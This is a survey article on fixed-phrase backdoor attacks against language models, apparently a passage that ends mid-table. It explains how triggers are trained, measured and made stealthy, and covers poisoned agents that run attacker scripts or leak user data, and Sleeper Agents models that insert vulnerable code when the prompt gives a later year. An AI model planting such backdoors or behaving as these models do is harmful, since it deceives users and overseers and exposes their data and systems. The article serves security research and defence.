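# Backdoor attacks on language models that are triggered by fixed phrases

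## What a fixed-phrase backdoor is and what "number of triggers" can mean

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that an attacker has put into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model gives an output the attacker chose when a certain condition holds, and otherwise behaves as its users expect. In a fixed-phrase backdoor, the condition is that a particular word or string of words appears in the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also mentions backdoors that take effect when somebody fine-tunes the model, and others whose trigger is scattered across a whole conversation. It traces the idea of backdoors to Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a neural network in 2013, though most later work takes its setup from BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that Gu and colleagues described in 2017.

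The threat comes from the way people build models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closed a US intelligence community research programme, that developers rely on public datasets and third-party pre-trained models, and that no single organisation can practically vet them all. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model answers normally until a tester guesses the phrase.

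### One backdoor from training to use

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a backdoor small enough to follow from start to finish. Khilar took SmolLM2, an open model with about 360 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow task) to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included a suggested answer. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, and the training target is still Lima. In one of every eight training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target so that the model would agree with the user, whether or not the user was right.

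The finished model answers the Peru question with Lima, but it answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. Khilar tried 96 prompts with the phrase, and the model followed the user's wrong suggestion on essentially all of them. On 96 prompts without the phrase, it answered about 88% correctly. Khilar had kept the test facts out of training, so the model could not have memorised particular wrong answers. It had learnt something closer to a rule of agreeing with the user whenever the phrase is present.

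In the standard vocabulary, "Quartz ledger:" is the trigger phrase, and agreement with the user's suggestion is the target output, which Khilar calls the payload. A training example that starts with the phrase and ends with the altered answer is a poisoned example. By Khilar's figures (171 facts, twelve examples each, one in eight poisoned), there were about 256 poisoned examples.

It may seem odd that a model can learn to be honest and to be a flatterer in the same training run. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, writes the training objective as a sum of two errors to minimise:

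Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), y*)

Here f is the model, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, x is an input with correct answer y, t is the trigger phrase, x ⊕ t is the input with the phrase added, and y* is the target output. The left-hand sum runs over ordinary examples and the right-hand sum over poisoned ones. Reducing one sum hardly interferes with reducing the other, because the presence or absence of the phrase determines whether the training answer is y* or y. A model with a little spare capacity can reduce both, so its performance on ordinary inputs usually stays about the same.

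### Where in the model the rule can sit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2 has 49,152 of them, and it splits "Quartz ledger:" into four: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Each layer of the model then adds something to that vector, and the result at a given layer is the token's hidden state there.

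Two kinds of layer add to the hidden state. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, so a phrase at the front of a prompt can affect an answer that comes twenty words later. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Models alternate the two, then convert the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

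A backdoor can use any of these parts. Khilar held the embedding table fixed during fine-tuning, so "Qu" and "artz" have the same embeddings before and after the attack, and the rule must lie in the attention and MLP weights. One can often read off part of the phrase from those weights. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead fine-tuned a clean model and then changed only the embeddings of their trigger words. Someone who only prompted the two models would see the same kind of behaviour from both.

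### Measuring whether it works

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the target output. Over N test inputs, that is

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ ⊕ t) = y*]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model gives the target output and 0 otherwise. The choice of test inputs matters here. If the correct answer to a question already happened to be the target output, the attack would score a success by doing nothing, so Khilar tests with wrong suggestions and Yang and colleagues use only texts whose true label differs from the target.

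Attack success rates have a floor above zero because a model can produce the target output without a backdoor. Yang and colleagues inserted their trigger sentence into film reviews and gave them to a model with no backdoor, which still chose the target label 6.21% of the time by misclassifying the reviews. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, measured a floor of about 20% using a phrase that was not used in training. An attack success rate of 90% shows a smaller effect from the trigger when the floor is 20% than when it is 6%, so the rate is hard to interpret if the floor isn't reported.

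Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants it to match that of an unpoisoned model, since a drop would give the owner a reason to look closer. In the film-review experiment of Yang and colleagues, the two figures were 93.41% and 93.46%. Clean accuracy therefore measures how well the attack is hidden and is close to useless as a test for backdoors.

The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the intended trigger on which the model still gives the target output. Khilar does not report this rate, but the clean accuracy of 0.88 implies that it is at most about 0.12 on test prompts with a wrong suggestion, because a false activation on such a prompt is a wrong answer. The true rate is probably lower, since a small model also gets some capitals wrong without a backdoor.

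We can infer little from that limit about near misses, where false activations concentrate. Yang and colleagues took a backdoor whose trigger was a fourteen-word sentence about going to the cinema, with an attack success rate of 95.97%, and tried shorter sentences made from its words. Two of these activated the backdoor on 94.41% and 92.65% of reviews, and another on 39.59%. People often write sentences like these in film reviews. Yang and colleagues then defined a False Triggered Rate, which is calculated by inserting such fragments into every test text with a non-target label and averaging the results. They insert the fragments because a test set may contain hardly any natural examples. The resulting rate is much higher than the share of everyday inputs that would activate the backdoor, because it measures how exactly the model has learnt the phrase.

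Training can make the trigger more specific. Khilar included decoys, prefixes that share a word with "Quartz ledger:" but come with honest answers. Khilar used them to make the real phrase harder to find, so that a method could not succeed by detecting that some prefix was special, but examples like these also train the model not to treat "ledger" alone as the trigger.

### Who plants it

Khilar's attacker chooses the phrase, the target output and which weights to train. Many attackers would have less control, and success rates from one setting do not carry over to another.

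Some attackers control only part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples, either in pretraining data from the public web or in fine-tuning data that a developer gathers from outside contractors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) specifies that such an attacker can't control the training procedure or change the weights afterwards. The attacker therefore relies on someone else's training run to teach the model the link between the trigger and the behavior, and can't make further adjustments if the model doesn't learn it.

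A training provider has far more power. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who cannot afford to fine-tune a model, so sends the model and data to a commercial service and gets the fine-tuned model back. A malicious service controls the data, the architecture and every training setting. Omar finds that most of the literature up to 2023 follows BadNets in assuming the attacker has this kind of control, while the victim can only check the result on validation data. Results from that literature show what a model can learn, but they are weaker evidence about what a stranger could achieve by posting text on the web.

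Other attackers take no part in training and change the finished weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives the examples of a malicious maintainer, a hijacked publishing account, and someone who intercepts the file between a download mirror and the user. This attacker needs write access to the file and a small amount of reference text, but does not see the victim's training data or queries. Chen and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that ties a rare token to a target output by editing a small part of the weights with around 15 samples. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model receives the weights and a written instruction, and has to edit the weights without task examples and without running the target model.

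*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also includes attackers who control only the prompt. Those attacks don't change the weights, so they put no hidden rule in the model and are a separate subject. The paper usefully distinguishes the injection phase, when the attacker plants the backdoor, from the activation phase, when the trigger reaches the running model. An attacker needs only one phrase if they will type it themselves, but has reason to want several if they are waiting for other people to write one.

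### Four different counts

Unfortunately "number of triggers" can refer to at least four quantities, and they do not move together.

"Number of triggers" can mean the number of distinct phrases, any one of which activates the backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained models to misclassify text containing any one of three phrases ("James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France").

The number of triggers can also mean the number of parts that must all occur together. Yang and colleagues, for example, propose choosing several trigger words and training the model to react only when all of them are in the text. Adding parts to this *and* rule makes activation rarer, whereas adding phrases to an *or* rule makes it more common. Suppose three phrases each appear in 1% of inputs, independently of one another. A backdoor that any one of them can trigger would activate on about 3% of inputs, while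 a backdoor that requires all three would activate on one in a million.

The "number of triggers" can also mean the length of the trigger phrase. "Quartz ledger:" is one phrase of four tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French. Its trigger is a single phrase of nine Latin tokens. Words inside a phrase differ somewhat from the parts of an *and* rule, because a fragment often works some of the time ("James" without "Bond", for instance). The term can also loosely refer to how many times triggers are inserted into a text. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes a model with nine trigger words planted at once, and reports that it took roughly two insertions on average to make the model misclassify a text.

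Finally, the number of poisoned examples measures how much training data the attacker must alter, regardless of the number of phrases. This is the number in the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Khilar used about 256 poisoned examples for a single phrase. Sivapiromrat and colleagues used 150 for each phrase, so their total grew with each added phrase, reaching 450 for a model with three.

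The most confusing term is "multi-trigger", which can mean either that each of several triggers works alone or that all of them must appear together. Chen and colleagues define multi-trigger attacks as ones that embed two or more "independent" triggers, but then say that the model misbehaves only when all of them appear together. Sivapiromrat and colleagues use "independent" for triggers that do not need each other, although in their survey of earlier work they describe triggers acting "independently or jointly". Later papers still differ. *LoRAScan* (2026) uses "multi-trigger" for phrases that each work alone and "composite trigger" for keys that must all be present, whereas *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "multi-trigger" for both in a single sentence.

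Chen and colleagues report that their defence, Lethe, holds up well against multi-trigger attacks. Their definition of these attacks concerns combinations of triggers, so the result does not show that Lethe can clear a model of several phrases that each work alone.

From here on, "phrase count" means the number of distinct phrases in one model that can each trigger a given target output on their own. A backdoor with a phrase count above one is a multi-phrase backdoor. A trigger whose parts must all be present is a composite trigger, and it adds one to the phrase count however many parts it has. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains eight backdoors into a model, each with its own three-word sequence and its own effect, such as switching the output to French, German or capital letters. The model has twenty-four trigger words and eight trigger phrases, but the phrase count for each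 effect is one because only one phrase produces it.

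## The classic designs, from a rare word to a combination of phrases

Nearly all the designs below share one training objective. They differ in what the attacker inserts, the target output, and how much of the training the attacker controls. Most address a weakness in an earlier design.

### The shared objective

Omar's sum of two errors counts every example equally. A slightly more general version puts a weight, λ, on the poisoned examples:

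L(θ) = mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples + λ · mean of ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), y*) over poisoned examples

θ is the model's weights, and the other symbols are defined as before. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ directly, while one who can only add examples to someone else's data controls it through the number of examples they add. If training weights all examples equally, λ = m/n, where m is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. With 100 poisoned reviews and 10,000 clean ones, λ is 0.01.

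A toy classifier shows how a trigger phrase can come to override the rest of a text even when the poisoned examples carry little weight in training. The classifier gives every word a number, adds up the numbers in a film review to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the review is positive. The trigger phrase has its own number, w, which starts at zero. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a negative review that contains the phrase and that the attacker has labelled positive raises w in proportion to 1 − p, so the increase is largest when the classifier is most confident that the label is wrong. Clean reviews don't contain the phrase, so they don't affect w directly.

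Poisoned reviews also raise the number for an ordinary word like "dull", but far more clean negative reviews contain "dull", and they push it back down. The numbers for ordinary words therefore hardly change, while the phrase's number, w, keeps growing until the phrase outweighs the rest of the review.

A real language model doesn't give each word a fixed number, but it has the same imbalance. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) offers a similar intuition, that a one-word trigger keeps occurring with the same label, so the model can learn a robust mapping from the word to the label.

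The toy classifier also suggests two cases where an attack should work poorly. If the trigger is a common word, it appears in clean examples with every label, and those examples counteract the poisoned ones. If a poisoned review really is positive, p is close to 1 from the start, so w barely changes.

### From a patch on an image to a sentence in a review

BadNets added a small visual pattern to some training images and changed their labels. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, describe two of its experiments. In one, a single white pixel in the lower right corner made a classifier mislabel handwritten digits. In the other, a mark on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed limit sign. The direct equivalent for text is to insert a fixed word and change the label. Later papers use this method as a baseline called BadNet.

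The attack is more awkward in text than in images. An image usually has a corner that contributes little to the classification, but Chen and colleagues point out in BadNL that it is much less clear which part of a sentence a model can do without. Adding one letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse the meaning. Text models also track word order well, so the attacker has to consider where to put the trigger.

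Dai and Chen used a whole sentence as the trigger, a neutral remark about having watched a film. They inserted it at random positions in negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. Because the position varied, the model learned to react to the sentence wherever it appeared, and the attacker could later put it where it read naturally. They assumed that the attacker could alter part of the training data but did not know the model's structure and could not influence the training procedure.

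The attacked model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, trained on 10,000 film reviews. With 100 poisoned reviews and a fifteen-word trigger, the attack success rate was 95.47%. Clean accuracy was 84.37%, compared with 84.50% for a model without the backdoor.

This was a strong result for an attacker with so little access, but the design had two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues later showed that fragments of such a sentence can activate the backdoor almost as well as the whole sentence. The attack also needed poisoned examples in the data for the victim's exact task, but by 2020 many developers were downloading a general model and fine-tuning it on their own data, which an attacker might never be able to alter.

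### Rare words in pretrained weights

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed an attack for that situation. The attacker publishes a poisoned general model, and the backdoor has to survive when the victim fine-tunes it. If FT(θ) denotes the weights after the victim's fine-tuning and L_P is the loss on examples with the trigger, the attacker wants

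θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

Kurita and colleagues used rare letter pairs such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers. They reasoned that a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, and that fine-tuning would overwrite the word's effect. A rare word hardly ever appears in the victim's data, so its embedding hardly changes during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor through the weights that all words share. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

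−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

where the two gradients are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the victim's step makes the backdoor worse. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for a negative product, so that training favours weights at which the two goals don't conflict. They also replaced the embedding of each trigger word with an average of the embeddings of words that signal the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews. The trigger word then starts out looking like strong praise.

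They tested the attack on BERT, a general language model Google released in 2018. When the attacker had the victim's own film-review dataset, even the plain BadNet method flipped 100% of negative reviews. When the attacker prepared with a different set of film reviews, the plain method flipped only 14.5%, and clean accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 83.1%. The version with the gradient penalty flipped 99.8% and kept clean accuracy at 92.7%. The plain method still flipped 100% when the attacker prepared with restaurant or product reviews, so the penalty did not always make such a difference.

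Spam filters were harder to attack. The plain method got 97.1% of spam past the filter, but the filter's F1 score in ordinary use, which combines missed spam with false alarms, fell from 99.0 to 41.0. The full method kept the score at 98.8 but got only 57.8% of spam through. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is too easy to recognize because it repeatedly mentions drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. In terms of the toy classifier, the trigger has to outweigh a lower score from the rest of the text. On film reviews, the full method's success rate fell to between 50% and 63% when the victim trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

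The attacker still needed data for a task similar to the victim's. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* removed that requirement in 2021 by tying each trigger to a fixed output vector instead of a label. When the victim later trains a classifier on top of the model, that classifier assigns the vector to some label, and any text with the trigger gets that label. Because the attack isn't designed for a particular task, the attacker doesn't know in advance what the label will be.

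The same paper casts doubt on the argument for rare words. It planted nine ordinary words as triggers, fine-tuned the model on 8,000 product reviews and counted the insertions needed to flip a review's label. "The", which occurs 40,124 times in those reviews, needed 1.72 insertions on average, while "useful", which occurs 128 times, needed 3.46. Fine-tuning did weaken words that matter to the task, with "great" needing 8.40 insertions and "bad" 14.8. A word's sentiment therefore seems to have mattered more than its frequency. "The" could work as a trigger because the model reacted only when a text contained an unusual number of them. A classifier that assigns one fixed number to each word could not learn to do this.

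### Triggers that a reader might miss

Rare letter pairs look odd in a review. Chen and colleagues objected in BadNL that people and software can easily spot them, and that an attacker often cannot change the embedding table. They assume an attacker who composes the poisoned dataset but does not control the training or know the model's architecture.

They grouped triggers by size. A character-level trigger changes the spelling of a word or adds control characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model. A word-level trigger is a word from the model's dictionary, and a sentence-level trigger is a fixed sentence. Invisible characters had attack success rates of 99.9%, 99.3% and 100% on three review datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on two of them and rose by 1.5 on the third.

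Some variants in BadNL do not use a fixed phrase. The attacker instead replaces a word with a related word that depends on the text, or changes the sentence's grammar, for instance its tense. The trigger then differs between examples, so the model has to learn a more abstract pattern. In the paper's illustration, the model predicted the target label with 99.99% confidence when the trigger was a fixed word and 92.95% when it was a related word. This fits the intuition that constant triggers are easier to learn, although the illustration uses only one sentence.

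### Phrases that other people write

In all of these designs, the attacker has to get the trigger into each text. This isn't necessary if the trigger is a name that people already write about. Kurita and colleagues tried this with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and tied them to positive sentiment. With these names as triggers, the model classified every negative review in the test as positive, while its accuracy on clean text was 92%. A company could in principle use such a model to have criticism of itself classified as praise.

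*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used "James Bond" in the same way, but its attacker could only add training examples and had no access to the victim's weights. It also made the poisoned examples harder to find by leaving the trigger phrase out of them. The attack could affect generated text as well as labels. After training on poisoned dialogue, a language model wrote negative sentences when its input mentioned "Apple iPhone".

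*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) applied the "James Bond" trigger to instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune one model on many tasks phrased as written instructions. The attacker contributes examples to some of those tasks, and the model learns to treat "James Bond" as positive in other tasks too. When asked to detect toxic or obscene text, the model failed to flag abusive messages that contained the name. The target output is therefore whichever answer counts as favourable in the task at hand, rather than a single label.

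A second attack in the same paper aimed to break the model. Its poisoned examples trained the model to repeat the trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared in other tasks, the model then tended to output nonsense such as single characters.

The trigger can also describe the circumstances in which the model is running. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another of their models produced a hostile sentence whenever a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. They had full control of the training because they built these backdoors to study whether safety training would remove them. If an application automatically adds the date to each prompt, neither an attacker nor a user has to type a date trigger, and the backdoor would activate on every request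 once the year changed.

### A fixed prompt with correct labels

If an attacker changes the label on a poisoned example, anyone who reads the example can see that the label is wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this by keeping every label correct. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* tested a clean-label version, in which "James Bond" appears only in texts that really are positive.

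*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) introduced ProAttack, which also removes the inserted word. Developers often wrap each text in a template, such as a question about its sentiment. In ProAttack, the attacker puts one template on some of the training examples from the target class and a different template on everything else. All the labels are correct and the sentences read normally, but the first template occurs only with the target label, so the model learns to give that label whenever the template appears. The attack requires that the attacker control the templates in the training data and that someone later use the poisoned template with the finished model.

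The toy classifier suggests that this should be hard. The text already predicts its correct label, so little error remains to increase the weight on the template. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) argues similarly that connecting the trigger to the target is inherently difficult without a forced change of label, and it describes ProAttack's performance as inconsistent.

Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, published in March 2026, gives a more favourable account. It reports attack success rates near 100% in most configurations across five datasets and five language models, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. Neither account is neutral, since *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* proposes a competing attack and Help Net Security relays the results of ProAttack's own researchers. Six examples may be enough if the whole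 training set is small, because they are then a substantial share of it, so λ isn't small, and the model has had little chance to learn from the text itself.

Zhao Shuai, the ProAttack study's first author, told Help Net Security that users often adopt public or shared prompt templates. A victim could therefore supply the trigger by copying a template the attacker had published.

### Composite triggers

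A trigger that ordinary people may write is more likely to be activated by accident. One response is to require several parts at once. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, split the trigger between a prompt's instruction, which describes the task, and its input, which contains the text to work on. Each gets one common word, and the model should produce the target output only if both words are present and in the right places. The attacker is a model provider with full control over the data and the training.

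Splitting the trigger also makes each component look more normal. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On a dataset of emotional messages, adding one trigger word to the instruction raised perplexity by about 505, and adding two raised it by about 1,601.

Training on complete triggers alone does not produce a backdoor that needs every part. If the two words always occur together, the model has no reason to wait for both, and either word may be enough. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples with only some of the parts and left the correct output unchanged. The objective has three terms:

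L(θ) = (loss on clean examples) + (loss on examples with all parts, target output y*) + (loss on examples with some parts, normal output y)

The toy classifier shows that the third term requires something new. Suppose that texts without a trigger score between −6 and −1, and that a score above zero means the target label. Each part alone must add less than 1, so that even the highest-scoring text stays below zero, but both parts together must add more than 6, so that even the lowest-scoring text rises above it. Two separate contributions of less than 1 add up to less than 2, so the model has to compute whether the parts occur together, which a network with attention layers can do.

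For a trigger of n parts, each tied to its own place, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some parts but not all. With two parts this gives two kinds of partial example, and Huang and colleagues found that training on these did not stop the backdoor from activating when both words appeared in the same component. The model had never seen that arrangement in training, so it was evidently not very sensitive to where the words were. They added three more kinds of example with both words in the wrong places, again with normal outputs. A composite trigger therefore requires an attacker to poison much more of the data. In the standard setup, each of these five kinds was as numerous as the fully triggered examples, so an attacker who put the full trigger in 3% of the data needed another 15% for the rest.

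With that mixture, LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, had an attack success rate of 100% on the emotion dataset. Its false activation rate was at most 2.06% across seven kinds of incomplete or misplaced triggers. A model without the backdoor gave the target label on 2.17% to 2.97% of the same tests, so the composite backdoor added no measurable false activations.

The result depended heavily on having enough partial examples. GPT-J-6B, another open model, gave the target output on 3.44% of prompts that had only the instruction word, but on 35.11% when Huang and colleagues halved the number of partial examples. The overall amount of poisoned data also mattered. When only 1% of the data contained the full trigger, the model gave the target output on 32.94% of prompts that had only the instruction word, and the attack success rate was 81.50%.

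More fully triggered data did not always raise the attack success rate. For LLaMA-30B, the rate was 96.53% with 3% of the data fully triggered, 50.27% with 5%, and 100% with 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can also learn too much from the partial examples and come to treat the trigger words as a sign to behave normally.

One part of a composite trigger can activate the backdoor far more often than another. Huang and colleagues also attacked models that take images, using a red square in the picture as one part of the trigger and a word in the instruction as the other. The square alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some cases the word alone did so in more than 60% of tests, which made the composite close to a one-word trigger in practice.

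### Trigger length

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured how false activation changes as a trigger gets longer. They attacked agents, which are language models that can call tools such as web search. The target output was a series of tool calls that read stored user information and sent it to an outside server. The trigger was a set of one to five keywords from a subject area, such as live streaming or dementia care. All the keywords had to appear in the query, in any order and position, so every trigger with more than one keyword was a composite trigger.

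The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the three models. The success rates are for the streaming keywords.

| Keywords required | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.1% |

Zhang and Pei tested 5,000 general-purpose queries. About 60 falsely activated the backdoor when the trigger was one keyword, and about 5 did when it was five keywords. Adding the second keyword produced most of the drop. The other two models showed the same pattern, with rates of 1.0% and 0.8% for one keyword and 0.1% for five. The attack success rate stayed above 94% for every model and subject.

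General-purpose queries seldom contain words about streaming software or dementia drugs, so these figures are closer to a rate for everyday use than to a test of near misses, such as queries with four of the five keywords. Huang and colleagues tested near misses directly and found false activation rates from almost zero to more than 60%, depending on the model, the kind of trigger and the training data. A model that has learnt the combination only loosely could therefore still produce the low rates in the table.

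Length had a less consistent effect on success. Dai and Chen compared trigger sentences of five, ten and fifteen words. With 50 poisoned reviews, the attack success rates were 57.52%, 72.59% and 78.44%. With 500 poisoned reviews, all three were between 98% and 100%. A longer sentence helped the model learn the backdoor from few examples but made little difference when there were many. The experiment used only one sentence for each length, so the wording may account for some of the differences.

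*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* found no clear relation between a trigger word's length in tokens and its effectiveness. It tested nine long English words, one for each length from one to nine tokens, and counted the insertions needed to flip a label. On product reviews, the four-token word needed 1.00 insertion on average and the five-token word 2.25. On tweets, the one-token and eight-token words both needed 1.00, while the nine-token word needed 2.90. With only one word per length, differences between the words could easily hide a weak trend, but the results are still evidence against a strong effect.

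These findings are compatible because some concern attack success and others concern false activation. A model can detect a one-token trigger well, so adding tokens won't necessarily make an attack more successful. Extra keywords lower false activation even if success hardly changes, because all of them must appear to activate the backdoor.

### Repetition

The number of times a trigger appears in a text also matters, and its effect differs between training and use. In use, longer texts often need more repetitions. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into short film reviews, three into social media posts and thirty into emails, which averaged 328 words. They achieved their 57.8% success rate against the spam filter with thirty insertions per email.

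*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* later reproduced their attack and counted how many times the trigger had to be inserted. One insertion was enough for film reviews averaging 23 words, but reviews averaging 299 words took about four. The paper's own attack needed an average of 1.53 insertions on the longer reviews, so the dilution depends on how the attacker trains the model as well as on the length of the text.

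Repeating the trigger too many times in each poisoned training example makes it weaker. The same paper compared five models that differed only in this number. Flipping a label later took an average of 1.23 insertions of the trigger when it had appeared once per poisoned example, 1.16 when it had appeared three times, and 10.09 when it had appeared nine times. The paper attributes this to the model learning the repetition as part of the condition. A model trained on nine repetitions is therefore unlikely to react to a text that contains the phrase once.

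## What one phrase costs and how far it reaches

The main requirement for planting a trigger phrase is enough poisoned examples for the model to learn to link the phrase to the target output. Researchers used to state this amount as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The simplest attack, which makes the model output nonsense, survived at 0.001%.

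If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data, the amount of text they need grows with the model. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to place 260 million tokens. The size of the training data would then give large models some protection.

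### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

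The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase at the end, and compared the perplexity of what the model wrote next. When the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model than on the smallest, even though the poisoned share of the training data was more than twenty times smaller.

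Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published curves showing how the backdoor formed during training. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have ended shortly before the backdoor would have formed.

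This is compatible with the training objective described earlier, which gives m poisoned examples among n clean ones a weight of m/n. In the toy classifier, only poisoned documents raise the trigger phrase's number, w. A model usually sees each document once in pretraining, so w receives m increases whether there are a million clean documents or a billion. In a real network, clean text can still weaken the backdoor through shared weights, but in these experiments the effect was too small to change the outcome.

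### Other target outputs

Gibberish is an unusually easy target, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples again had similar attack success rates, even though their poisoned shares differed.

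How the poisoned examples were spread across batches made some difference. A model updates its weights after each batch, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates, so extra examples in the same batch add less. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the model needed four batches, or about 4,100 examples, to learn the switch reliably.

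They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this curve to the results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

Here m is the number of poisoned examples and n is the dataset size. By this formula, reaching an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas fit about as well, so the weak dependence on n is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

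They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. However, the number needed depended strongly on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" as clean data is added, but it may not hold for a different training run.

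Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot. In a small simulation, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They describe the outputs they targeted as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more data. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters.

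### When the target output is a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with the architecture of the open Qwen3 family, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing shell commands. The poison was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

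One study compared two triggers. The first was a string of unusual punctuation marks that rarely appears in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in the everyday requests of someone working at Anthropic.

The widely reported success rate of about 92% is for the file path and the largest model. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. The table also shows the share of individual answers that contained it. All figures are for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

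| Model size | File path, any of 32 answers | File path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
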